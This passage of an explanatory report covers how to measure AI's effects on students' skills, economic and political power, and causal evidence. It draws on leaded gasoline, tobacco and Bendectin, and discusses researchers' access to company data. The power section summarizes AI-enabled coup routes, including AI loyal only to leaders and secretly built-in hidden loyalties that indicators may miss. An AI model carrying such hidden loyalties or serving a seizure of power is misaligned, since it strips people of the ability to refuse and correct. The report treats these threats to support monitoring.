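| Fewer | Stay low | A harmful and lasting decline |

The checking group matters most if AI remains available. Suppose AI gets 5% of problems wrong. Students who notice and correct 60% of its mistakes end up with 2% wrong answers. If that share fell to 20%, they would end up with 4%. They may still do better than they would without AI, but the loss of judgment would have doubled their errors. The planted mistakes should stay equally hard to spot from year to year, or better AI could make students look worse at checking it.

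The ministry would need about 1,570 students per group, or 4,700 in total, to detect a change of 0.1 standard deviations between two years, and more if it sampled whole classes. It should reward correct answers, because students who are used to AI may give up sooner without it, and their lower effort could look like lower skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports experiments in which people persisted less after brief help from AI.

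The checking and refresher groups have no baseline from 2019 unless an older test included similar tasks, so those series would have to start now. A refresher would also have helped the students of 2019, so if today's students match the 2019 score only after a refresher, they have still lost some skill, though the loss is easy to reverse. The test would not show whether AI caused a decline. To find that out, the ministry would have to record students' AI use and compare schools or regions that adopted AI at different times.

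## Detecting concentration of power

Researchers can test thousands of students for a loss of skill, but they can't study power on that scale. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, and there are only about 200 countries. People who hold power may also control the records that would reveal it.

For measurement, power can be divided into three parts: control over resources, such as money and computing capacity; control over decisions, such as whom to hire or which protests to allow; and control over whether other people can refuse a decision or get it corrected. A company with 60% of an industry's sales has plenty of resources, but if its customers can leave within a week and a court can fine it, it has little control over whether others can refuse its decisions or get them corrected.

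When judging whether concentrated power does harm, what matters most is whether people can refuse or correct its influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts it also has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail.

### Slow erosion and sudden seizure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without anyone planning it. Economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, companies and states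 no longer need people, and votes and purchases may have less influence too. Firms and states that keep people in charge of every decision may lose to rivals that don't.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state tax AI profits and pay everyone an income would only move the problem, because people would then depend on a state that no longer needed them.

People can be disempowered in this way even if power isn't concentrated. If a thousand competing firms were all run by AI, the market would not be concentrated in the usual sense, but people might have little say in any of the firms. Those people might still be rich, so living standards would be a poor warning sign.

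*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a faster route to concentrated power. Someone who wants to seize control of a country today needs many people to help, and those people can refuse. AI could remove this check in three ways. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only them. Someone could secretly build loyalty to themselves into systems that others then deploy. Or a few people inside a company or government could keep the most capable AI for their own use.

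Indicators could catch some of these mechanisms in time, but not all. The speeds below are rough guesses.

| Mechanism | Likely speed | What an indicator could catch |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces workers as the main source of income | Years or decades | Labor's falling share of income |
| States rely less on taxing work | Years or decades | A change in where tax revenue comes from |
| AI replaces soldiers and officials | Years to prepare, days to carry out | The preparation, but not the coup |
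| A few people control the strongest AI | Months | The number of people with access, if the developer discloses it |
| Hidden loyalties | Unknown | Probably nothing, without inspection of the AI itself |

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That is a reason to doubt the forecasts, but indicators don't depend on this assumption. If progress stalls, the indicators should stop changing.

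### Why this is the hardest case

The six-city pollution study had too few cities to rule out coincidence, and a study of leading AI companies would have about as few companies. Adding countries would help less than it seems to, because countries copy one another's laws and buy from the same suppliers.

Researchers also have no society unexposed to AI to use as a baseline. A country that bans AI still trades with countries that use it, competes with their companies and has to defend itself against their armies. Its own institutions may change as a result.

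Causation also runs both ways between AI and power. Rich companies can buy more chips, which may make them richer. A government that faces few checks may be the first to buy AI for surveillance, which could then weaken the remaining checks. A correlation between surveillance and weak accountability would not show whether surveillance weakened accountability, weak accountability led to surveillance, or both. Knowing which came first helps somewhat, but a government may start dismantling checks before it has the technology because it expects to have it soon.

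### Market shares

The standard measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. For four firms with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of sales:

HHI = 40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of firms' squared percentage market shares, is 2,500 for four equal firms and 10,000 for a single firm. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so the biggest firm can contribute more than half of the total. The 2023 US merger guidelines treated a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

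The result depends on what counts as the market. Suppose the four firms sell chatbot subscriptions:

| Market | Shares (%) | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot subscriptions | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 |
| Chatbots and AI features in other software, a market twice as large | 20, 15, 10, 5, and ten other firms with 5 each | 1,000 |
| Chatbots for lawyers, which only two of the firms sell | 80, 20 | 6,800 |
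| Computing capacity that the four firms rent from two suppliers | 70, 30 | 5,800 |

All of these figures are correct. A law firm that wants to switch chatbots should look at the third row, and a government worried that one supplier could shut down most chatbots should look at the fourth. But a company that wants to look small will prefer the second, so an agency should define the market before it sees the results.

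*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) from business ties between AI companies. On the usual scale, it was about 540 for computing and hardware and 360 for models, far below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. The study still calls the network highly concentrated because its Gini coefficient was 0.835. This measures inequality, from 0 if all companies are equal to almost 1 if one has everything, and it rises when there are many tiny companies. For example, if 20 companies out of 1,000 shared all the ties equally, the Gini coefficient would be 0.98 but the HHI only 500.

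The study also found that concentration rose between December 2022 and June 2026. But it counts ties rather than sales, so it may understate the power of a company that has few customers but great power over them, such as the only maker of a vital machine.

High concentration doesn't establish market power either. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, reviews research suggesting that the reason concentration rose matters more than its level. A firm may grow because its product is better or because it bought its rivals. The paper also cites a finding that US concentration rose nationally but fell locally from 1990 to 2014. Both can happen if a national chain opens in towns that each had one shop, because each town then has two shops while one company owns more of the country's shops.

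### Computing capacity

Computing capacity is an attractive indicator because the most capable models need a lot of it and large data centers are hard to hide. But a company's share of the world's chips doesn't equal its share of AI capabilities. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) distinguishes "meek" metrics, on which performance has a ceiling, from "mighty" ones, on which extra computing keeps improving performance.

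Suppose a rival always has a tenth of the leader's computing capacity, and each tenfold increase in capacity halves the error rate on a medical exam. When the leader gets 20% of the answers wrong, the rival gets 40% wrong. After both have added enough capacity, the leader gets 1% wrong and the rival 2%, so the gap has shrunk from 20 points to one. If each tenfold increase instead doubles a trading firm's profits, the leader always earns twice as much as the rival, and the gap in dollars grows as both add capacity.

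The same share of chips could bring a temporary lead or a permanent one. The share also doesn't show who decides how to use the chips, or whether a court could order their owner to stop.

### Labor's share of income

Workers' share of income is probably the most widely cited sign of a shift in economic power. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of US income.

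Labor's measured share of income depends on the definition. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts labor's share of nonfarm business output at about 53% in the second quarter, the lowest since its series began in 1947. Kulveit and colleagues use a third source, in which labor's share of gross domestic product (GDP) stayed at around 60% for over a century. Comparing 60% with 49.6% would suggest a fall of about 10 points, but some of that gap comes from definitions, since the lower figure counts only employee compensation and leaves out what self-employed people earn. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) also names GDP as the denominator instead of gross domestic income. The two should be equal in theory but differ in practice because statisticians estimate them from different data.

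Most of the fall in labor's share came too early for AI to have caused it. Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that the share held at around 63% through the late twentieth century and began a sustained decline in the early 2000s. After the pandemic it fell to 1.6 points below its earlier level, a pattern similar to previous recoveries. This decline came from changes within industries, as it did around the previous two recessions, rather than from a shift toward industries that employ fewer people.

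Some of the decline is also an artifact of accounting. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says the economy is rewarding capital ownership over labor*, describes an estimate by the Goldman Sachs economist Abhay Duggirala, who attributes about 40% of the 7.5-point fall since the 1990s to measurement:

- After a tax reform in 1986, many business owners began to report as profit what they had previously reported as wages.
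- Computers and software wear out or become obsolete quickly. Replacing them adds to measured output without enriching anyone, so labor's share of that output falls.
- Official figures count pay in company stock only when employees can claim it, and more pay now takes this form.

Duggirala considers the other 4.5 points real, and attributes them mostly to higher markups, automation and weaker bargaining power. Automation could include AI, but it began long before AI did. In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Gregory Daco says that the recent productivity gains largely predate AI. Axios' *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026) quotes a JPMorgan economist who finds that the return on capital was higher after the pandemic than before it, which also points to a cause other than AI.

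AI may still have contributed to the latest drop. If it did, labor's share should have fallen more in industries that use AI heavily. Suppose it fell from 60% to 56% in those industries and from 60% to 58% in others. Difference-in-differences would then attribute 2 points to AI, assuming labor's share would otherwise have changed equally in both groups. Lost entry-level jobs are unlikely to explain much of the national drop, because beginners earn a small part of total pay.

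A fall in labor's share of income, even one caused by AI, is not by itself a concentration of power. If pay rises by 2% while total income rises by 4%, labor's share drops from 50% to 49% although workers are better off. The labor share also doesn't distinguish between profits that go to millions of pension savers and profits that go to five founders, so it should be reported alongside ownership figures. Lichtenberg cites Federal Reserve data showing that the wealthiest 10% of US households hold the vast majority of stock.

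### Taxes, lobbying, votes and democracy scores

Governments' reliance on taxing labor is the indicator closest to what Kulveit and colleagues fear about states. Its main weakness is that tax categories don't separate income from work and income from ownership. Income tax also covers dividends and capital gains, and a programmer's stock grants count as pay, so a boom in AI companies' share prices could make a state look more dependent on workers. A state that raises little from taxing wages may also need people as soldiers, nurses and voters.

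Lobbying records show spending rather than influence. A company may spend more because it is gaining power or because it is losing arguments, and a company that a government can't do without may hardly need to lobby. The records also miss other forms of persuasion. The tobacco industry, an example from Kulveit and colleagues, spent decades shaping public attitudes as well as policy.

Votes in a company can be more concentrated than ownership. A founder with 10% of the shares has 53% of the votes if those shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one. Chains of companies have a similar effect. A founder who owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of a second, which owns 51% of a third, controls the third with a claim to only 13% of its profits. *Power and Control in Complex Networks* (2026) reviews measures that, unlike the HHI, account for such chains. But these measures only identify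 who could make a decision. A founder with 53% of the votes may in practice defer to lenders, a government or an AI adviser.

Democracy indices cover whole countries and go back decades, so they have a baseline from before AI. However, elections and courts can lose influence without disappearing, and an index that mainly checks whether they exist would not change. Expert ratings could register the loss, but experts' standards may drift. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) found that experts' ratings had worsened while more objective indicators, such as how often incumbents lose elections, had changed little.

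### Whose preferences policy follows

A more direct test of people's power over a government is whether policy follows their wishes when others disagree. Gilens and Page (2014) applied this test to 1,779 US policy issues from 1981 to 2002. For each issue, they used a survey question about a proposed change to estimate support among people with middle incomes and those at the 90th income percentile. They also recorded the positions of major interest groups and whether the government adopted the change within four years.

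When Gilens and Page put average Americans, affluent people and interest groups into one model, the latter two had substantial influence. A policy change had about an 18% chance of adoption when one in five affluent people supported it, and 45% when four in five did. The average American's preferences had a "near-zero" effect, according to the paper, as quoted in USC Bedrosian Center's *Effect of Average American on U.S. Government’s Policies*.

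In *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, Bashir (2015) disputes that the model can separate the groups' influence, because affluent and average people mostly want the same things. Suppose they agree on 90 of 100 proposals. If the government adopts a proposal that both support, nobody can tell whose support mattered, so the evidence comes mainly from the other 10. Bashir's simulations suggest that the test can greatly underestimate the influence of middle-income people. More recently, Enns argued in *How a Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research* that a methodological choice misled this line of work, which more than 8,250 academic titles have cited.

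The near-zero estimate is therefore weak evidence that average Americans have no influence, but the design could still help track change. Researchers could record what the public and the main AI companies want on each proposal and follow only the proposals on which the two disagree. If the companies used to win half of these disputes and now win 70%, something has probably shifted in their favor.

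This would be slow. By the formula used for the depression cohort, detecting a rise from 50% to 70% takes about 90 disputes in each period. Gilens and Page's dataset had about 80 issues a year. If a tenth of them set AI companies against the public, each period would have to last about 11 years.

### Do states that need people less serve them less?

Countries whose governments rely on oil revenue, which political scientists call rentier states, are a precedent for Kulveit and colleagues' argument about taxation. These governments need less from their citizens, so if dependence on taxpayers makes governments accountable, oil wealth should hold democracy back.

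In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested this with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic five years later, after adjustment for income, religion and earlier levels of democracy. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross found some support for three explanations: low taxes and generous spending reduce the pressure for accountability, oil revenue pays for repression, and oil-based growth doesn't bring the changes in education and work that encourage democracy.

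Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, objected that oil countries may differ from others in lasting ways that such adjustments miss. They assembled data going back to 1800 and tracked countries before and after they came to rely on oil or minerals. Greater reliance was not associated with authoritarianism, and in many versions of the analysis it was associated with more democracy.

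The two approaches can disagree. In a hypothetical example, country A scores 2 on a 10-point scale of democracy before it finds oil and 3 afterward, while country B, which has no oil, rises from 6 to 8 over the same years. Comparing the countries at the end suggests that oil lowered A's score by 5 points, but comparing A with its own past suggests that oil did no harm. Difference-in-differences gives a loss of 1 point, because A's score rose by 1 point while B's rose by 2.

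Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the relationship between oil and democracy had changed. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil, and the money reached the state only after governments nationalized the industry. Allowing for this break, Andersen and Ross found evidence in Haber and Menaldo's own data that oil had obstructed democracy since then. The reply is plausible, but it makes the conclusion depend on a few recent decades.

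The dispute suggests tracking who receives the profits from AI as well as how large they are. If AI companies keep the profits and pay little tax, the state still needs its workers' taxes, and the companies gain power instead of the state. AI may also pose a greater risk than oil does, because oil states still need people to serve as police and soldiers, and AI might eventually do that work.

### The case that competition will reverse the trend

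Concentration may have little to do with AI. Labor's share of income began to fall two decades before ChatGPT, and national concentration in US product markets was already rising in the 1990s. AI could even reverse the trend if small firms can use it to do work that once required a large staff.

Open models, which anyone can download and run, strengthen this argument. If they stay close behind the best commercial models, customers can leave a supplier that raises its prices or changes its terms. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* predicts that laggards will eventually catch up on metrics with a ceiling, provided their hardware and algorithms keep improving exponentially, even if more slowly than the leader's. On metrics without a ceiling, the advantage of heavy investment lasts. Users of open models still need chips, and a few companies may control the supply.

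Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition pushes firms to hand decisions to AI, so although competition is a good safeguard against one company dominating, it doesn't address their concern. Prices and market concentration could both fall while people lose influence. To detect that loss, researchers would need to track the measures Kulveit and colleagues propose, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and the amount of money it spends unsupervised. Because a company could count a manager's quick approval as a human decision, auditors would also have to check how often managers reject what the AI proposes.

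### Signs to agree on in advance

Waiting for proof is especially risky here, because a successful concentration of power removes the means of correcting it. Suppose an indicator falls by half a point a year and random variation moves it by about one point. It would take around eight yearly readings to have a good chance of detecting the trend, and longer to establish that AI caused it. A company or government could become very hard to challenge in that time.

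It is therefore worth measuring whether correction still works, without waiting to learn whether anyone has abused their power. Governments, companies and outside researchers could agree now on signs such as these:

- A ministry fails a yearly drill in which it has to replace its main AI supplier within 90 days.
- The share of appeals against automated decisions that reach a person with authority to reverse them falls below an agreed level.
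- An AI developer misses the deadline for complying with a regulator's order twice in a year.
- A police force or army introduces AI that can carry out an order to use force without anyone in a position to refuse.
- One person can direct a company's strongest unreleased model without a second person's approval or a record that outsiders can inspect.
- More than an agreed share of government revenue comes from a few AI companies.

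The exact levels would be partly arbitrary. Kulveit and colleagues include among their open research questions the thresholds beyond which people lose influence, and note that there is often no outside reference point for measuring how well a society serves its members. Individual signs can also mislead. Fewer successful appeals might mean that the automated decisions have improved, so an independent panel should re-decide a random sample of the cases.

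Whoever collects the data should not answer to the organizations it describes, and should publish the results on a fixed schedule so that people notice when a report is missing. Changing the definitions should require the consent of several parties. Otherwise, a government that failed its supplier drill could extend the deadline from 90 days to a year and report a success.

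## Deciding whether the evidence justifies action

No single study has established that AI is harming a whole population, and proof of some harms may come too late to prevent them. Governments, schools and companies therefore have to judge from incomplete evidence how likely AI is to be the cause, and whether that likelihood justifies action.

### How weak studies add up

Several weak studies can be convincing together, provided they aren't all wrong for the same reason. Suppose someone thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. Three studies then support it, and each result is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If the studies' errors are independent, the odds become 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 to 4, or 27 to 4, a probability of 87%. If one shared flaw would produce the same result in all three, the odds rise only to 3 to 4, a probability of 43%.

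Repeating a study doesn't remove a flaw in its method. Austin Bradford Hill gave an example in his 1965 lecture, *The Environment and Disease*. In it, researchers ask patients awaiting surgery for a stomach ulcer about recent crises at home, and compare them with hernia patients. A man whose wife has just left him can postpone a hernia operation but not treatment for a perforated ulcer, so crises will seem to cause ulcers however often researchers repeat the study. Hill gave more weight to similar results from quite different methods, an approach epidemiologists now call triangulation. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* quotes this passage in its review of modern approaches.

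Combining different kinds of evidence works best when their likely biases point in opposite directions. Comparisons of occupations may overstate AI's effect on hiring because of remote work, while comparisons of firms may understate it because rivals of the firms using AI may also hire less. If both comparisons found a fall in hiring, neither bias alone could explain it. So far, comparisons of occupations show a fall, but Danish workplaces where employers encouraged chatbots don't show a larger fall than others, so the evidence has not converged.

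### Hill's nine viewpoints

Hill listed nine aspects of an association to consider before calling it causal. His best example was a nickel refinery in South Wales. Among about 1,000 workers and pensioners, 16 died of lung cancer and 11 of cancer of the nasal sinuses between 1929 and 1938. The expected numbers at national rates were one and a fraction of one. Other cancers were no more common than expected, and all the excess deaths were among men who worked in the chemical processes. The refinery changed its methods in 1923, and nobody who started work after that year developed nasal cancer.

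The association was strong and specific, and it disappeared after the change. But nobody had confirmed it at another refinery or knew which substance was responsible. Hill still accepted the association as proof of a grave hazard. He warned against "hard-and-fast rules of evidence" and held that none of the nine viewpoints was conclusive or indispensable.

Many people have still used Hill's viewpoints on causation as a checklist. The Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation, describes their use in court as a rigid test of scientific evidence. *Causal Inference in Non-Allergic Asthma Associated with Obesity* says that Hill required one of them, temporality, which means that the cause comes first, but Hill required none of them. A cause must precede its effect, but data can mislead about the order.

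The viewpoints can also help assess non-chemical exposures. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* uses them to assess whether for-profit ownership worsens care, because randomly assigning owners to nursing homes would be unethical. The table applies the viewpoints to the claim that AI has reduced entry-level hiring.

| Viewpoint | Question | Evidence on entry-level hiring | Support for AI as a cause |
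|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | How large is the association? | A 19% gap in ADP's payrolls, but a much smaller gap in a national survey | Weak to moderate |
| Consistency | Do different researchers find it in different places? | Falls in exposed occupations in several countries, but no larger at Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots | Mixed |
| Specificity | Does it affect particular people or outcomes? | Young workers lost ground in exposed occupations; older workers did not | Fairly strong |
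| Temporality | Did the cause come first? | The gap widened after ChatGPT's release, but junior hiring may have started falling months earlier | Mixed |
| Gradient | Does more exposure go with a larger effect? | Young people's employment grew least where people hand over more tasks to AI | Fairly strong |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | AI can do many tasks that firms give to beginners | Moderate |
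| Coherence | Does it fit other known facts? | Graduate unemployment has not jumped, perhaps because other occupations grew | Weak |
| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the outcome? | No experiment on hiring yet | None |
| Analogy | Has a similar cause had a similar effect? | Earlier machines replaced some routine work | Weak |

The favorable rows should not count equally, because almost any claim about automation can satisfy plausibility and analogy. Specificity and the gradient matter more, since a general slump in hiring would not produce either. However, a 19% gap is small enough for an ordinary confounder to explain, unlike the ninefold risk in Cornfield's calculation. On balance, AI has probably reduced the hiring of beginners in some exposed occupations, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

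### The 1925 conference on leaded gasoline

Whether evidence of probable harm is enough to justify action depends on who has to prove what. American officials faced this question in 1925, when leaded gasoline had been on sale for two years. *A 'Gift of God'?*, by Rosner and Markowitz, recounts that five workers died within days of one another in October 1924 at a New Jersey plant that made the lead additive, and 35 others had severe symptoms such as tremors and hallucinations. New York City, Philadelphia and other places banned the fuel. On May 20, 1925, the Surgeon General brought industry, labor and health experts together in Washington.

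The deaths were discrete incidents, and everyone at the conference agreed that factories had to prevent them. They disagreed about what small amounts of lead in exhaust would do to the general public. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that conditions would worsen so gradually that leaded gasoline would be in nearly universal use before the public or the government noticed. By then, he said, people would also have bought large numbers of cars designed for it. Rosner and Markowitz place this warning at the conference, while *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* dates it to a speech a month earlier.

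Kehoe, then a consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, promised that the company would stop distributing its fuel at once if anyone showed "an actual hazard". But he argued that nobody should discard such a useful product on the basis of opinion. A hospital director named Touart proposed instead that the company withhold the fuel until someone had shown conclusively that it was not poisonous.

*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) explains why Kehoe's rule suited the company whether or not leaded gasoline was harmful. The company was right to sell it if it was harmless, and if it was harmful, proof would take many years while the public bore the damage.

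There was a reasonable case for Kehoe's rule. The fuel made engines more efficient at a time when people expected oil to run out, and nobody can prove that a product will never harm anyone. The president of the American Public Health Association said that city statistics gave no grounds for a ban. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, argued that 27 months of sales should have revealed any poisonings. But ordinary health records from that period could not have revealed a loss of a few IQ points.

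The case for Touart's rule was that doctors already knew that lead was a cumulative poison, and that the company was better able than the public to pay for tests. Alice Hamilton, a leading authority on lead, pointed out that inspectors could control conditions in a factory but not in a whole country.

The companies also exaggerated what a ban would cost by claiming there was no alternative. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) cites internal memos and a 1922 paper in which the companies' own researchers discussed other ways to prevent knocking, including blends of gasoline and alcohol.

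Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. The committee had seven months and studied 252 men, most of them drivers and garage workers. It found "no good grounds" for a ban, but warned that wider use might cause chronic disease over time and urged the government to continue the research, which it never did. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, write that Ethyl and General Motors conducted and funded all studies of the additive for the next 40 years. A federal appeals court did not rule until 1976 that regulation under the Clean Air Act should come before the harm and ideally prevent it.

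### When the alarm is false

Touart's rule can also do harm, as happened with the morning-sickness drug Bendectin. Its American maker withdrew it in 1983 after lawsuits blamed it for birth defects. Large studies found no such risk, and US regulators approved the same two active ingredients again in 2013. For 30 years, American women had no approved drug for morning sickness, and hospital admissions for severe vomiting in pregnancy rose after the withdrawal. The case is a counterexample to Hill's view that restricting a morning-sickness drug on slight evidence would do "no great harm" if the suspicion proved wrong.

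In *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, Phillips and Goodman (2004) mention the morning-sickness drug Bendectin and criticize Hill for dismissing women's preferences, but they defend his larger point that the evidence required should depend on what is at stake. They object to waiting for proof of harm and to waiting for proof of safety, because under either rule a lack of knowledge determines the decision. Instead, they propose weighing the expected gains and losses of acting, whether or not the evidence is conclusive.

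### A rule for acting

The simplest version of that alternative is to act when:

P × L > C

Action is justified when P × L > C, where P is the probability that the exposure is doing harm, L is the loss that the action would avert if so, and C is the cost of acting. This means P must exceed C ÷ L. If the loss is ten times the cost, the threshold is 10%.

Suppose a program to fund trainee places costs $100 million. It would save young people $1 billion in earnings if AI is shutting them out of jobs, and would achieve nothing otherwise. At a probability of 30%, the expected saving is $300 million, so the program is worth funding even though it will probably achieve nothing. The calculation counts only the losses that the program would prevent. If it could save only half of those earnings, the probability needed to justify funding it would rise from 10% to 20%.

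A significance test can't replace this calculation. A p-value of 0.05 does not mean the harm is 95% likely, and the harm may still be likely enough to justify action even if a study misses that cutoff.

Bellinger and Bellinger cite an estimate that the fall in US children's blood lead levels between 1976 and 1999 was worth $110 billion to $319 billion for each year's group of two-year-olds. At the lower figure, even a 5% probability of harm would have justified spending up to $5.5 billion a year to prevent it.

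### Waiting for better data

Acting now may pass this test and still be worse than waiting for a better study. Suppose the probability of harm is 20%, acting costs 1 unit, and acting prevents a loss of 10 units if the harm is real. Acting now gains 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 unit on average. The alternative is to wait a year for a study that will settle the question and act only if the harm is real.

If a tenth of the loss becomes unavoidable during that year, waiting gains 0.2 × (9 − 1), or 1.6 units, so waiting is better. If half the loss becomes unavoidable, waiting gains only 0.2 × (5 − 1), or 0.8 units, so acting now is better. In general, acting now is better when:

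P × loss during the wait > (1 − P) × C

The left side is the expected damage from waiting, and the right side is the expected saving from not acting against a harm that turns out not to exist.

| Share of the loss that becomes unavoidable during the wait | Act now if the probability of harm exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 50% |
| 25% | 29% |
| 50% | 17% |

If the whole loss becomes unavoidable, waiting is useless and the threshold returns to 10%. Lead is close to this case for a child already exposed, because the brain damage is irreversible. A missed first job may be easier to make up for, although someone who never gets the training may earn less for years.

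An action should require less evidence if it is easy to reverse. If the cost comes in ten equal yearly payments and the program can stop after the study, a year of action costs only 0.1 units. If it averts 1 unit of loss that year, the threshold for acting now falls from 50% to 10%. A ban that bankrupts a company is harder to undo, so it should require more evidence.

The value of waiting also depends on the study. These figures assume the study gives a definite answer, but some studies mainly postpone a decision. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* describes how New Zealand officials, supported by a supplier of lead additives, wanted a national blood survey before deciding whether to reduce lead. Other countries had already acted, and existing New Zealand data suggested a hazard. Before agreeing to wait, decision-makers should specify which results would change their minds.

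If the guessed loss is large enough, the rule can justify almost any action, even when the loss is very unlikely, so decision-makers should check whether their choice holds across a range of plausible estimates. Adding up gains and losses also hides who gains and who loses. Leaving lead in gasoline, for example, saved companies the cost of removing it but lowered children's intelligence.

### How lead and tobacco companies funded doubt

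Whoever controls the evidence can influence P. Before the 1925 conference, General Motors paid the US Bureau of Mines to test leaded exhaust on animals. The first contract left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By June 1924 the company could comment on manuscripts before publication, and two months later the Ethyl Corporation gained the right to approve them. The bureau used the trade name "ethyl" in internal letters to avoid the word "lead". It reported little danger to the public, but critics noted that the animals' cages were well ventilated and free of lead dust.

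Kehoe then ran the main laboratory for lead research while serving as Ethyl's medical director. According to Nriagu, the industry built the laboratory and paid Kehoe's salary, except for one dollar a year from his university. Kehoe's mistaken belief that typical lead levels were natural survived for decades partly because few independent scientists had money to test it. When Clair Patterson challenged it in 1965, representatives of Ethyl offered to fund research favorable to the company. Patterson refused, and soon lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

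Industry ties also affected expert reviews. According to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, several contributors to a 1972 National Research Council report on airborne lead had links to the oil and additive industries. The EPA did not base its health assessment on the report, but the lead industry used the report in public relations.

Tobacco companies explicitly aimed to create uncertainty about whether smoking was harmful. In 1954 they promised in a joint newspaper advertisement to fund research into smoking and health, and for decades they maintained that the question was still open. A 1969 memo from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson contains the sentence "Doubt is our product".

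Company funding can determine which questions researchers ask and which answers they publish, though it does not make a result false. Under Kehoe's rule, each unanswered question was a reason to keep selling.

### What AI companies control

Doll and Hill could study smoking without the tobacco companies' help by asking doctors how much they smoked and then checking death certificates. Researchers can ask people about AI too, but users rarely remember exactly what a chatbot told them or know when the company changed the model, while the company has records of both. Parikh and colleagues contrast AI with drugs and pollution, where governments require reporting that gives researchers independent access to data.

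AI companies publish some evidence voluntarily, including OpenAI's figures on users in distress and Anthropic's study of disempowerment. Neither was flattering, which suggests that companies don't publish only good news. But outsiders can't rerun the analysis on the same conversations, and they don't know what the companies have chosen not to publish.

The strongest legal right of access to company data comes from Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act. It applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, generally those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers apply to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. Their project must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, such as threats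 to public health or elections, or companies' measures against those risks. If the regulator approves, it orders the company to provide the data. The procedure opened in October 2025.

Google Search is a designated service, so researchers should be able to request data on its AI summaries. The article covers a chatbot only if it belongs to a designated service or the Commission designates it separately. It doesn't cover AI products that companies sell only to employers, so it would be little help in studying entry-level hiring.

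AI-specific laws provide less access. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models, but it gives independent researchers no general right to usage data. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for developers to let outside evaluators test their models. These tests can show what a model can do, but not how it has affected its users. Incident-reporting duties don't provide that information either, because they apply to discrete events.

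### Privacy and trade secrets

Companies have good reasons not to hand over raw conversations. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and removing names may not hide who they are. Researchers can often avoid seeing the text by sending their code to the company, having an auditor check that it runs correctly, and receiving only totals. Adding random noise of a few hundred to a count of 500,000 would protect individuals and barely affect the trend. Users could also donate their own records, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

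Trade secrets are a more limited problem. Usage data could reveal which customers a company is winning, and details of its safety filters could help people evade them. Article 40 lets a company ask for changes to a data request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would create serious security risks or expose confidential information, but the company must then propose another way to meet the request. This compromise is sensible if the regulator makes the final decision. These objections justify secure access and delayed publication, but not letting a company veto unwelcome findings, as Ethyl could.

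### Matching the response to the evidence

Hill did not require the same proof for every action. He would have restricted a morning-sickness drug on slight evidence and replaced a probably carcinogenic industrial oil on fair evidence, but he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or a fuel they liked. Responses to AI can follow the same principle, with cheap and reversible steps first:

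| Response | Evidence needed | Example for entry-level hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | A plausible mechanism and a possible large loss | Add questions about AI use to employment surveys |
| Disclose | An association that other data could confirm or refute | Require large employers to report hires by age and occupation |
| Test | Some support from different kinds of study | Give AI tools to randomly chosen branches of a company first, and compare hiring |
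| Restrict | Strong evidence of harm, or weaker evidence if the loss is large and irreversible, and reason to think the restriction would reduce it | Limit a particular use of AI in one occupation, with an expiry date |

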